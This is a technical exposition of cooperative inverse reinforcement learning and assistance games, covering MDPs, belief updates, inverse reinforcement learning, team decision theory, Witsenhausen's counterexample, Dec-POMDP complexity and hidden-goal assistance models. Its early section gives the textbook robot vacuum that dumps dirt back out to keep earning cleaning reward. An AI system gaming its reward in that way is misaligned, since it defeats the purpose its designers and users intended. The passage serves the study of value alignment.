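# Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Assistance Games: The Formal Model

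## Background: decision processes, beliefs and inferring rewards from behaviour

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the same goal, which only the person knows. It has two players, a Human (H) and an Assistant (R, for "robot", the usual word in the early papers), who receive the same payoff. A reward parameter θ, which only H observes, determines the payoff in each situation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in a paper of the same name. They meant it as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine's actions serve the values of the people around it. The definition builds on older theory about planning under uncertainty and inferring a person's goals from their behaviour.

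### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a single decision-maker in a world whose state it can always see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard form, which has these parts:

- S, a set of states of the world;
- A, a set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
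- r(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s (lower-case, to keep it apart from R, the assistant);
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value V(s) is the discounted reward that the decision-maker can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

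V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected value of the next state, discounted by one step. An optimal policy has the highest value from every starting state. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then behaving optimally.

All of this takes r as given, but a plausible r can make bad behaviour optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the action of cleaning up dirt. Suppose that cleaning a dirty floor earns 1, every other action earns 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot that cleans the floor once and then rests collects 1 in total. A robot that cleans the floor, dumps the dirt back out and repeats collects 1 at every second step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26. Dumping dirt is therefore part of the optimal policy, and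 a planning algorithm that finds this policy is working correctly.

### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the decision-maker cannot see the state. After each action it receives an observation o, with a probability O(s′, a, o) that depends on the action and on the state in which the world has landed. One observation rarely settles the matter, so the decision-maker keeps a belief b, a probability distribution over the states, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

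b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief to calculate the probability of each state after the action. The factor O then weights each state by how probable the decision-maker's latest observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells, in which cell 3 is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays where it is. The robot starts with a belief of 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, then moves east and does not see the goal. Before this observation is taken into account, the move gives cell 1 a probability of about 0.067 (0.1 × 1/3 from cell 1 and the same from cell 2), cells 2 and 4 a probability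 of 0.3 each, and the goal the remaining 1/3. The observation rules out the goal, so the other probabilities are divided by their sum, 2/3, which gives a belief of 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 over the four cells. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in cell 4 rises to 0.736.

The belief is a sufficient statistic, which means that once the decision-maker has it, no further detail about past actions and observations would help. One can therefore treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observable MDP, in which the reward for an action is its average reward under the belief. Even a world with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs, and planning over them is hard. However, this formulation handles actions that gather information in the same way as any others. Asking for directions, for example, takes time but sharpens the belief, and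 it is optimal when the improvement is worth the delay.

The definition allows the hidden part of the state to be what a person wants instead of a location. The person's actions are then the observations.

### Shared payoffs and private information

A game has two or more players, each with a set of actions and a payoff that depends on everyone's actions. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same payoff, so there is no conflict of interest. The players can still fail by choosing actions that don't fit together, as when two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side.

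Private information is anything that one player observes and another does not. In the usual model, the hidden quantity is drawn from a prior distribution that all players know, and only one player observes the result. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which H wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato). Both players receive a reward of 1 if they make the dish H wants and 0 otherwise. H cannot tell R which dish that is, which represents the difficulty people have in saying what they want. H has no motive to mislead R, but R starts out not knowing which dish H wants. Only the soup uses tomato, so if H reaches for a tomato, R gains evidence that H wants soup.

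### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated it in 2000, starts from measurements of an actor's behaviour over time and tries to determine the reward function that the actor is optimizing. This is useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify as a reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng write that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify the right weights for these factors.

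In its cleanest form the problem supplies an MDP without its reward function, together with an optimal policy π, and asks for r. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state Ng and Russell's answer for rewards that depend only on the state. Let r be a list with one reward per state, P_a the table of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π the same table under the policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

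(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r works out to the value of each state under π, so the condition compares where π leads with where a would have led. It holds if no single departure from π, in any state, takes the actor somewhere better.

Each of these inequalities is linear in r, so the rewards that satisfy them all fill a whole region. Amin and Singh distinguish three reasons why many rewards fit the same behaviour. Consider a person who takes coffee every morning from a counter that also has tea and water. A reward of 0 for all three drinks fits, because every choice is then optimal, and further observation can never exclude it. Rewards of 1 for coffee, 0.9 for tea and 0 for water also fit, and they still fit if all three are multiplied by 10 (10, 9 and 0) or increased by 1 (2, 1.9 and 1). Amin and Singh regard this freedom to rescale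 and shift as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents, because rewards that differ only in this way lead to the same optimal policies in every environment.

The remaining cause is too little evidence, and it does matter. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the coffee mornings no better than rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9, but the best drink when the coffee runs out is different under each. Seeing what the person chooses on a morning with only tea and water would distinguish them. More generally, Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can set any transition probabilities, on a fixed set of states and actions, needs only a small (logarithmic) number of experiments to remove this kind of ambiguity. Few learners can change a person's environment so freely, and Amin and Singh also treat the case where the learner can only choose from a fixed set of environments.

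The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes IRL as inherently ill-posed for this reason. Some recent theory studies the ambiguity itself. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes which rewards remain possible under given data and assumptions, whereas much earlier work added assumptions until only one reward was left. How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application, which makes it unnecessary to choose among them.

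Abbeel and Ng's algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, r(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. The value of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. If a machine finds a policy whose totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the policy's value is also within ε of the expert's, for any weights of length at most 1. The machine therefore performs about as well as the expert without recovering w. But this guarantee only covers a machine that does the expert's task in the expert's environment. An assistant whose abilities or part of the job differ from the human's cannot rely on matching her behaviour, so it matters which reward is the true one.

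### The noisily rational human

People also slip. Under the test above, a single morning on which our coffee drinker takes tea is enough to exclude every reward that ranks coffee strictly above tea. The common repair is Boltzmann rationality, a model in which better actions are more likely but no action is certain:

Pr(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a in state s if the reward parameter is θ, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes nearly certain to choose the best action.

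With this formula, an assistant can infer rewards by updating its beliefs. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: H values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, or the reverse. If β is 2, seeing H choose coffee once multiplies the odds that H prefers coffee by e², about 7.4, and raises the assistant's belief from 0.5 to 0.88. A second choice of coffee raises it to 0.98. If β is 0, H's choices don't change the assistant's belief, however many it observes.

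Noise can even reduce the ambiguity, because mistakes carry information. With coffee, tea and water on the counter and β at 2, a person with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0 takes tea on 42% of mornings; with rewards 1, 0 and 0.9 she takes it on 7%. A perfectly rational person would never take tea in either case, so her choices would not distinguish the two. Some ambiguity remains even with noise. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the probabilities, and an observer who does not know β cannot tell strong preferences from careful choice, since only the product of β and Q enters the formula. When decisions come in sequences, more rewards fit the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analyse a close relative of the Boltzmann model, entropy-regularized decision problems, where the actor also gains from keeping its choices random. They characterize all the rewards that lead to a given policy and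 resolve the ambiguity with demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

### What inverse reinforcement learning leaves out

One obvious way to build a helpful machine with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is to have it watch a person, infer her reward function and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this approach.

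One problem with IRL is that a machine may adopt a person's reward function as its own. For example, people's behaviour often shows that they want coffee, especially in the morning. A machine that learns this by IRL and adopts the reward function will want coffee itself, which doesn't help the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is easy to fix by giving the machine a single fixed objective, to maximize reward for the person. The machine can then use what it learns about her reward function to pursue that objective better.

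The fix settles who gets the cup and also keeps the machine's uncertainty in the decision. Suppose the assistant that is 0.88 sure H prefers coffee can ask her first, which lowers the reward by 0.05. Bringing coffee at once earns 0.88 on average, while asking and then bringing the right drink earns 0.95, so an assistant that maximizes H's expected reward under its belief will ask. A machine that has adopted its best guess as its own reward function calculates a reward of 1 for bringing coffee at once, so it won't ask, because asking would only lower that reward.

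The other flaw, which they consider less obvious and harder to repair, concerns teaching. IRL assumes that the observed behaviour performs the task efficiently, but efficiently making a cup of coffee while a machine watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the machine where the spare coffee is and say what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. The machine might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or brew a pot under supervision, even if its first attempts were undrinkable.

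IRL does not model any of this because, as Malik and colleagues put it, it implicitly treats the robot as a passive observer and the human as an expert who acts in isolation. A person who knows that a machine is learning from her has good reason to act differently, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that doing so can be better than demonstrating expert behaviour. Her teaching may also lead IRL to infer the wrong reward. If she walks to the cupboard to show the machine the spare coffee, an algorithm that assumes she is only making a cup must treat the detour as an error or as evidence that she likes going to the cupboard.

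A POMDP with θ in its hidden state would cover the machine's side of the problem if we could specify in advance how H behaves for each θ. But a person who teaches follows no such fixed rule, because her best action depends on how the machine will interpret it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made H a player in a game, which is meant to formalize a machine whose fixed aim is to maximize the human's reward without knowing what that reward is.

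## Team decision theory and decentralized control

In the 1950s, economists began to study groups whose members share a single payoff but must each act on information that the others lack. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, called such a group a team. He wanted to analyse organizations mathematically and started with teams as a particularly simple kind. Control engineers later met the same problem in systems such as power grids, where each station takes its own measurements and regulates equipment that affects the whole network.

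### Team optimality and person-by-person optimality

*Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955) set out the basic mathematics. It appeared in a journal in 1962, and later writers credit its main theorem to Radner.

In a team problem, chance draws a state and each member learns something about it. A member's strategy γ is a rule that assigns an action to everything the member might learn. Once everyone has acted, the team bears one loss, which depends on the state and on all the actions. (Control theorists usually minimize a loss instead of maximizing a reward, which only changes the sign.)

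Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, in *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, give an example with three states and two members, whom we can call Ann and Ben. Ann chooses up or down and can tell only whether the state is 1. Ben chooses left or right and can tell only whether the state is 3. The team's losses are:

| State | Probability | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
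|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In state 2, neither Ann nor Ben knows the state, although they would if they pooled their information. Each has four strategies, so there are sixteen pairs. In the best pair, Ann chooses up in state 1 and down otherwise, while Ben chooses left in state 3 and right otherwise. The losses in the three states are then 0, 1 and 0, for an expected loss of 0.3.

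Write J for the expected loss. A pair of strategies (γ₁\*, γ₂\*) is team-optimal if no other pair does better:

J(γ₁\*, γ₂\*) ≤ J(γ₁, γ₂) for all γ₁ and γ₂

It is person-by-person optimal if neither member can do better by changing strategy alone:

J(γ₁\*, γ₂\*) ≤ J(γ₁, γ₂\*) for all γ₁, and J(γ₁\*, γ₂\*) ≤ J(γ₁\*, γ₂) for all γ₂

Game theorists would call a person-by-person optimal pair a Nash equilibrium of a common-payoff game. Every team-optimal pair is also person-by-person optimal. For Ann and Ben the converse holds too, because only the best pair is person-by-person optimal.

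The reverse fails in many other problems. Suppose two friends lose each other in a town and neither has a phone. Each can go to the museum or the station, and both receive the same payoff:

| | Friend 2 at museum | Friend 2 at station |
|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 at museum | 10 | 0 |
| Friend 1 at station | 0 | 4 |

Meeting at the museum is team-optimal. Meeting at the station is person-by-person optimal, because a friend who went to the museum alone would cut the payoff from 4 to 0. The station would still be person-by-person optimal if meeting at the museum were worth 1,000. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) points out that a person-by-person optimum can therefore be arbitrarily worse than the team optimum. A search that improves one member's strategy at a time will never reach the team optimum if it starts with the friends meeting at the station.

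Team theory usually assumes that the members, or a designer, choose all the strategies together in advance. Such a planner would pick the museum. This assumption matters because, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treating a team as a single decision-maker preserves the best achievable value but does not specify which optimal combination each member will aim for. If the museum and the station were both worth 10, friends who had made no plan could know that 10 was attainable and still miss each other.

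### Radner's theorem

Radner found conditions under which person-by-person optimal strategies are unique and team-optimal. The information must be static, meaning that each member's observations depend only on chance, not on other members' actions. The loss must also be continuously differentiable and strictly convex in the members' joint actions, like a bowl with a single lowest point.

For example, suppose two people choose amounts of work a and b, with a loss of (a + b − 10)² + a² + b². They want to produce 10 units between them, but also to limit their effort. The best a for a given b is (10 − b)/2, and the best b for a given a is (10 − a)/2. If b starts at 0 and they take turns adjusting, beginning with a, their successive choices are 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125 and so on. Both amounts approach 10/3, where the loss is lowest.

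If a team's loss is not smooth, a choice that no member can improve alone may not be best for the team, even when the loss is strictly convex. Suppose one member chooses a, another chooses b, and the loss is 2|a − b| + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)², which has a sharp crease where a equals b. At a = b = 0 the loss is 2, and neither member can reduce it alone. For example, raising a to 0.1 increases it to 2.01. If both members moved to 1 together, the loss would fall to 0. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) shows by example how to compute optimal strategies with linear programming when payoffs are piecewise linear.

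The theorem's best-known application is to the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) case, where observations are linear, the loss is quadratic and the random quantities are normally distributed. If all members but one use affine strategies (a constant plus a multiple of what they observe), the remaining member faces a standard one-person problem whose solution is also affine. Some set of affine strategies is therefore person-by-person optimal, and by Radner's theorem it is also team-optimal.

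The theorem does not apply to the friends in the town because they choose between two places, not along a continuous scale. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that even static team problems are NP-hard in general, so an efficient general algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Some engineers conjectured that affine strategies would remain optimal in any LQG problem, including those where members act one after another. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, refuted this with two controllers, C₁ and C₂, who each act once:

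1. Chance draws a starting position x₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. C₁ sees x₀ exactly and moves the position by u₁, so that x₁ = x₀ + u₁.
3. C₂ sees y₁ = x₁ + v, where v is normal noise with standard deviation 1. C₂ sees neither x₀ nor u₁.
4. C₂ subtracts u₂, which leaves a final position x₂ = x₁ − u₂.

Both controllers minimize the expected value of k²u₁² + x₂². C₁ observes the position exactly but incurs a penalty for moving, weighted by k², while C₂ can move without penalty but has only a noisy observation of the position.

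C₂'s problem is easy once C₁'s strategy is fixed. The best u₂ is the expected value of x₁ given y₁, and the remaining cost is the squared error of that estimate. C₁ can reduce the error by using u₁ to push x₁ close to 0, which leaves little to estimate. C₁ can also use u₁ to send C₂ a signal, by arranging the possible values of x₁ so that C₂ can tell them apart despite the noise.

Take k = 0.1 and σ = 10. If C₁ uses a linear strategy, x₁ = λx₀, and C₂ responds optimally, the expected cost is

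(1 − λ)² + 100λ² / (1 + 100λ²)

The first term is C₁'s effort and the second is C₂'s estimation error. Two values of λ minimize the sum, which is 0.99 at both. At λ ≈ 0.99, C₁ does almost nothing and C₂ makes an error about as large as the noise. At λ ≈ 0.01, C₁ cancels nearly the whole displacement, which takes a large effort. Witsenhausen shows that adding constants doesn't lower the cost and that, whenever kσ = 1 and k is below 1/2, the best affine cost is 1 − k².

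His nonlinear alternative has C₁ move every positive x₀ to +10 and every negative x₀ to −10. If x₀ is 7, C₁ moves it by 3, at a cost of 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. C₂ might then observe y₁ = 9.2. The only possible positions are +10 and −10, so the position is almost certainly +10, and C₂ subtracts 10 to finish at 0. C₂'s strategy, u₂ = 10 tanh(10y₁), in effect rounds the observation to the nearer of the two values. Its expected squared error is below 10⁻¹⁹, so nearly all the cost comes from C₁'s move, which costs 2(1 − √(2/π)), or about 0.404, on average. This is 59% less than the cost of the best affine pair. A linear strategy can rescale the range of positions, but it can't gather them at two well-separated points.

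The best affine pair is still person-by-person optimal, because either controller would do worse by departing from it alone. If one controller's strategy is affine, the other faces an ordinary one-person LQG problem, whose solution is also affine. To improve on the affine pair, the controllers have to adopt the two-point code together, just as the friends have to switch to the museum together. Radner's theorem does not apply, because C₁'s action changes what C₂ observes.

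The two-point code isn't optimal either. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair exists but could not find it. He reported lower costs from codes with more levels, which he then adjusted numerically. *An ordinal optimization approach to optimal control problems* (1999) still called the problem unsolved and reported a solution 50% better than his. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) attributes the difficulty of such problems to their information pattern, in which the controllers have different information and what is available at one stage may be unavailable later. A single controller that loses earlier information can therefore face the same kind of problem as a team.

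### Partially nested information and signalling

Ho and Chu identified a large class of problems in which the trouble does not arise, those with partially nested information. In Mahajan and colleagues' statement of the condition, whenever one member's action can affect what a second member observes, the second also knows everything on which the first based that action. Under this condition, affine strategies are optimal in LQG problems even when members act in sequence. The later member knows the earlier one's strategy and information, and so can calculate the earlier action and subtract its effect from the observation. This leaves a static problem, which Radner's theorem covers.

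Witsenhausen's problem becomes trivial if C₂ also sees x₀. C₁ then does nothing, C₂ subtracts x₀, and the cost is 0. C₁ has no reason to signal because C₂ already knows everything a signal could convey. In the original problem, C₁ affects C₂'s observation and knows something C₂ does not. This violates the condition and makes signalling worthwhile.

Radner's theorem depends on a convex loss, and signalling makes the loss non-convex. Suppose a person signals to a housemate by putting her cup on the left when she wants coffee and on the right when she wants tea. The reverse code would work just as well. But if she chose between the two codes at random each morning, the housemate could learn nothing from the cup's position. If the loss were convex, a mixture of two good strategies would be no worse than their average, but here it is much worse.

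Affine strategies can still be optimal when the condition is violated. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar study a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's and find that affine strategies are optimal when the cost contains no product of the two decisions. Witsenhausen's cost contains one, since (x₀ + u₁ − u₂)² includes the term −2u₁u₂. Witsenhausen also showed that a change of probability measure can turn any problem of this sort into a static one. Mahajan and colleagues consider this of little practical use because so little is known about solving static problems outside the LQG case.

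### The decentralized POMDP

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually describe teams that act over many steps with a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). For two agents, it has these parts:

- S, a set of states, including a starting state;
- A₁ and A₂, the agents' sets of actions;
- T(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that the two actions lead from state s to state s′;
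- r(s, a₁, a₂), the one reward that both agents share;
- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the sets of observations that each agent might receive;
- O(a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂), the probability that agent 1 observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂ after the actions lead to s′;
- h, the horizon, which is the number of steps.

A local policy specifies what an agent does after each possible sequence of its own observations. A joint policy consists of one local policy per agent, and the aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward. The model reduces to a POMDP when there is only one agent. Garrido-Merchán notes that with several agents it is exactly what game theorists call a partially observable stochastic game with a common payoff.

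Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give the example of two robots trying to meet as soon as possible on a grid. Each robot knows its own location but can't see the other, and a move sometimes leaves it where it was. The robots can agree on a plan beforehand, but once they set out, each must act on its own observations.

### Why a second agent makes planning harder

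*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) measures how much harder planning becomes. It considers whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. For a fully observable MDP, this question is P-complete, so a computer can answer it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For a POMDP, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and known exact algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case.

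The decision problem for Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete with two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, although finding one may take longer. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the hardest problems in the class, including this one, have none. Nobody has proved the same for POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact algorithm for Dec-POMDPs to need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 result that even approximating the optimal solution is, in general, in the same complexity class.

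The proof uses the puzzle of covering an n × n grid with tiles. The rules fix the tile in one corner and specify which tiles may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues convert the puzzle into a Dec-POMDP that randomly selects two grid positions bit by bit and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own position without knowing the other agent's position. They receive 0 if their answers could belong to the same valid tiling and −1 if not. For instance, the tiles must be identical if the positions coincide, and must be allowed side by side if the positions are adjacent.

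The agents can be sure of receiving 0 only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. The method resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms, where only a complete and consistent story holds up under every possible pair of questions. A single agent that saw both positions would need only two tiles that fit together, and could give different answers the next time. The puzzle's description is also far smaller than its solution. For a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, picking the positions takes only 40 random steps, but each local policy has to specify 1,048,576 tiles.

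A POMDP avoids this because its one agent needs only its belief about the state to choose well. Two agents with different observations have different beliefs about the state. Each robot on the grid also needs to consider what the other has observed, because that determines where the other will go next.

Mahajan and Mannan explain why no shared belief can fill the same role. A summary that every agent can calculate can use only information they all have. If agents chose their actions from the summary alone, each would ignore its private information, which would usually reduce the team's reward. The plan must therefore specify, for each value of the summary, a rule that maps private information to actions, and the number of possible rules can be enormous. The common-information approach of Nayyar and colleagues plans over such rules.

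### Easier special cases

The NEXP result describes the worst case, and many teams have more structure. Goldman and Zilberstein examine how much various restrictions help:

| Restriction on the problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete |
| The agents pay for actions and are rewarded for reaching a goal | NEXP-complete |
| Neither agent affects the other's part of the state or observations, and their observations together reveal the full state | NP-complete |
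| As in the row above, with a single goal and the same cost for every action | P-complete |
| Agents can tell each other everything at no cost, and this reveals the full state | P-complete |

Planning is much easier when the agents are independent, meaning that neither can affect the other's part of the state or observations. If their combined observations also reveal the full state, each agent needs to know only its current local state and the time. Without independence, each agent still has to remember its whole sequence of observations, even if the agents have a goal. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, Goldman and Zilberstein's formula gives 2¹⁰²⁴ local policies in the general case, a number with 309 digits. With independence and two local states, it gives 2²⁰, or about a million. If the two robots have a single meeting place and every move is penalized equally,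 each can plan the quickest route there and ignore the other.

These restrictions make the problem easier to solve largely by removing the influence that makes signalling possible. Goldman and Zilberstein distinguish three uses of an action: to gather information, to change the environment, and to communicate indirectly through what another agent observes. C₁ communicates in this third way when it moves the position to +10. An assistance game cannot exclude indirect communication, because R learns what H wants by watching H act.

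### What an assistance game adds

As in team theory, the players in an assistance game share a single payoff but have unequal information. But in an assistance game, R does not know the payoff itself, meaning what H wants the two of them to achieve. C₂, by contrast, knows the cost formula and lacks only the position, and the two robots know that they are supposed to meet.

This changes the notation only slightly. If θ is part of the state, the reward becomes a known function of a partly hidden state, and the game is a Dec-POMDP in which H observes everything and R observes everything except θ. But R can learn about θ only from H's actions, whereas C₂'s noisy measurement would give it a fair idea of x₀ even if C₁ did nothing. R would learn nothing about θ if H acted the same way whatever she wanted, and if she does act differently, what her actions mean depends on the strategy she is following.

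H's actions therefore affect what R knows, but R cannot see the θ on which she bases them, so the information is not partially nested. H has the same reason as C₁ to choose some actions for what they reveal. In one respect, her position is simpler than that of the agents in the tiling puzzle, because she sees everything R sees, while each of those agents knows something the other does not.

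## Earlier models of assistance that treat the human as part of the environment

Several earlier models of assistance fix H's strategy in advance, which determines how the assistant interprets her actions. The designer specifies how H behaves for each goal she might have, and the assistant plans around her as it would around any other uncertain part of its environment.

Some of these assistants served a single task. COACH, for example, prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. The goal was always the same, and the hidden variable was how responsive the person was. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues wanted a framework that would cover many tasks and goals.

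### The hidden-goal MDP

Their model is the hidden-goal MDP. An earlier version, which Fern and colleagues published in 2007 under the same title, called it an assistant POMDP. With H for the person and R for the assistant, it has these parts:

- S, a set of world states, which R can always see;
- G, a finite set of goals that H might have;
- A and A′, the actions of H and of R, where A′ usually includes doing nothing;
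- T(s, g, a, s′), the probability that action a, by either of them, leads from s to s′ when the goal is g;
- r(s, g, a), the reward for that action, counted from H's point of view;
- π(a | s, g), the probability that H takes action a in state s when her goal is g;
- the probability distributions of the starting state and the goal.

Each episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal, and the goal stays fixed throughout. H and R then take turns until they reach the goal or run out of time. R sees everything H does but not the goal, and it tries to maximize the expected total reward. H's policy π doesn't have to be good, but it must be given or learned from H's past behaviour.

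R keeps a belief b over the goals. When H takes action a in state s, the update is:

b′(g) = b(g) π(a | s, g) / Σₖ b(k) π(a | s, k)

The sum runs over all goals k. Suppose H stands in the middle of a grid, with wood to the north, food to the east and gold to the north-east. She wants one of the three, and R considers them equally likely. Under π, she steps north with probability 0.9 if she wants wood, 0.1 if she wants food and 0.5 if she wants gold. After one step north, R's belief is 0.60 for wood, 0.07 for food and 0.33 for gold.

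If R knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP, in which H's next move is part of what happens after R acts. A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a collection of MDPs, one per goal, and R doesn't know which one it is in. Later models have kept this form. *NOPA* (2023) describes a household helper that sees the state of the home and the actions of the person it is helping, and has to infer that person's goal.

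### Why optimal assistance is hard

Fern and colleagues prove that planning in a hidden-goal MDP is, in the worst case, as hard as in a general POMDP, even though only the goal is hidden, it never changes, and every action H takes may be evidence about it. In both, deciding whether R can achieve a given expected reward within a short horizon is PSPACE-complete. If every action has only one possible outcome, the problem becomes NP-complete for ordinary POMDPs but remains PSPACE-complete for hidden-goal MDPs, because H's policy can supply the randomness that the environment lacks.

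The proof turns logical claims into assistance problems. One such claim is that for every value of x₁, some value of x₂ makes both "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" true. H's hidden goal is one of these two clauses, chosen at random. She sets x₁ by tossing a coin, R sees the result and sets x₂, and R earns 1 if the hidden clause is true. R can always earn 1 by setting x₂ to the opposite of x₁, which satisfies both clauses. If R had to choose x₂ first, one of the clauses would fail half the time, so the best expected reward would be 0.75. R can guarantee a reward of 1 exactly when the logical claim is true, and deciding whether such claims are true for long formulas is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

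In this construction, H's coin tosses reveal nothing about her goal until the episode is over. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological and look for a narrower model in which H's behaviour is more informative.

### Helper actions and the myopic policy

The narrower model is the helper-action MDP. For every action a that H can take, R has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she would walk through. If H takes a immediately after R has offered the matching help, they earn a bonus of 1. There are no other rewards. Three assumptions make the model well behaved:

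- H is competent without help. For each state and goal there is a set of acceptable actions, and she always chooses one of them.
- H always accepts useful help. If R's offer matches an acceptable action, she takes that action.
- A wrong offer does no harm. H carries on as she would have done, and R only misses the bonus.

Optimal planning is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random. But Fern and colleagues show that a simple policy does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal. R keeps a list of the goals that are consistent with everything H has done. At each step, R scores every possible offer by adding up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which H would accept it, then makes the offer with the highest score. The policy is called myopic because R considers only the next offer and ignores what it might learn.

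An assistant that knew the goal would earn a bonus at every step. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of this, which here is the number of offers that H refuses. For the myopic policy, the expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior over goals:

expected refusals ≤ Σ_g p(g) log₂(1/p(g))

where p(g) is the prior probability of goal g.

The bound holds because every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose R offers help with action a, and H refuses and takes action c. Her refusal rules out every goal for which a was acceptable, and her choice rules out every goal for which c was not. If the goals for which a was acceptable held at least half of the remaining probability, her refusal removes at least that half. If they held less than half, so did the goals for which c was acceptable, since R would otherwise have offered help with c,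 and only those goals can remain. After n refusals, the remaining goals have a total prior probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal is always among them, so n can't exceed log₂(1/p(g)). Averaging this limit over the goals gives the entropy.

For example, suppose H is looking for one of four folders, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. She will refuse at most one offer if she wants the first folder, two if she wants the second and three if she wants either of the others. The expected number of refusals is therefore at most 1.75, however many steps the search takes.

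R does not need an accurate prior. If it treats all goals as equally likely, H never refuses more than log₂|G| offers, where |G| is the number of goals. With 226 goals, H refuses at most seven. No policy can do much better in general. Fern and colleagues describe a branching search in which any assistant has an even chance of being wrong at every step, so its expected regret is half of log₂|G|. Fern and Tadepalli's 2010 paper, *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, first presented these results and used them to explain why simple policies had worked well in earlier experiments.

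The myopic policy is optimal if H has only one acceptable action for each state and goal. Her behaviour is then the same whatever R offers, so R learns the same amount from every offer and loses nothing by ignoring how much it would learn. If she has several acceptable actions, R's offer can change which one she takes and therefore what R learns.

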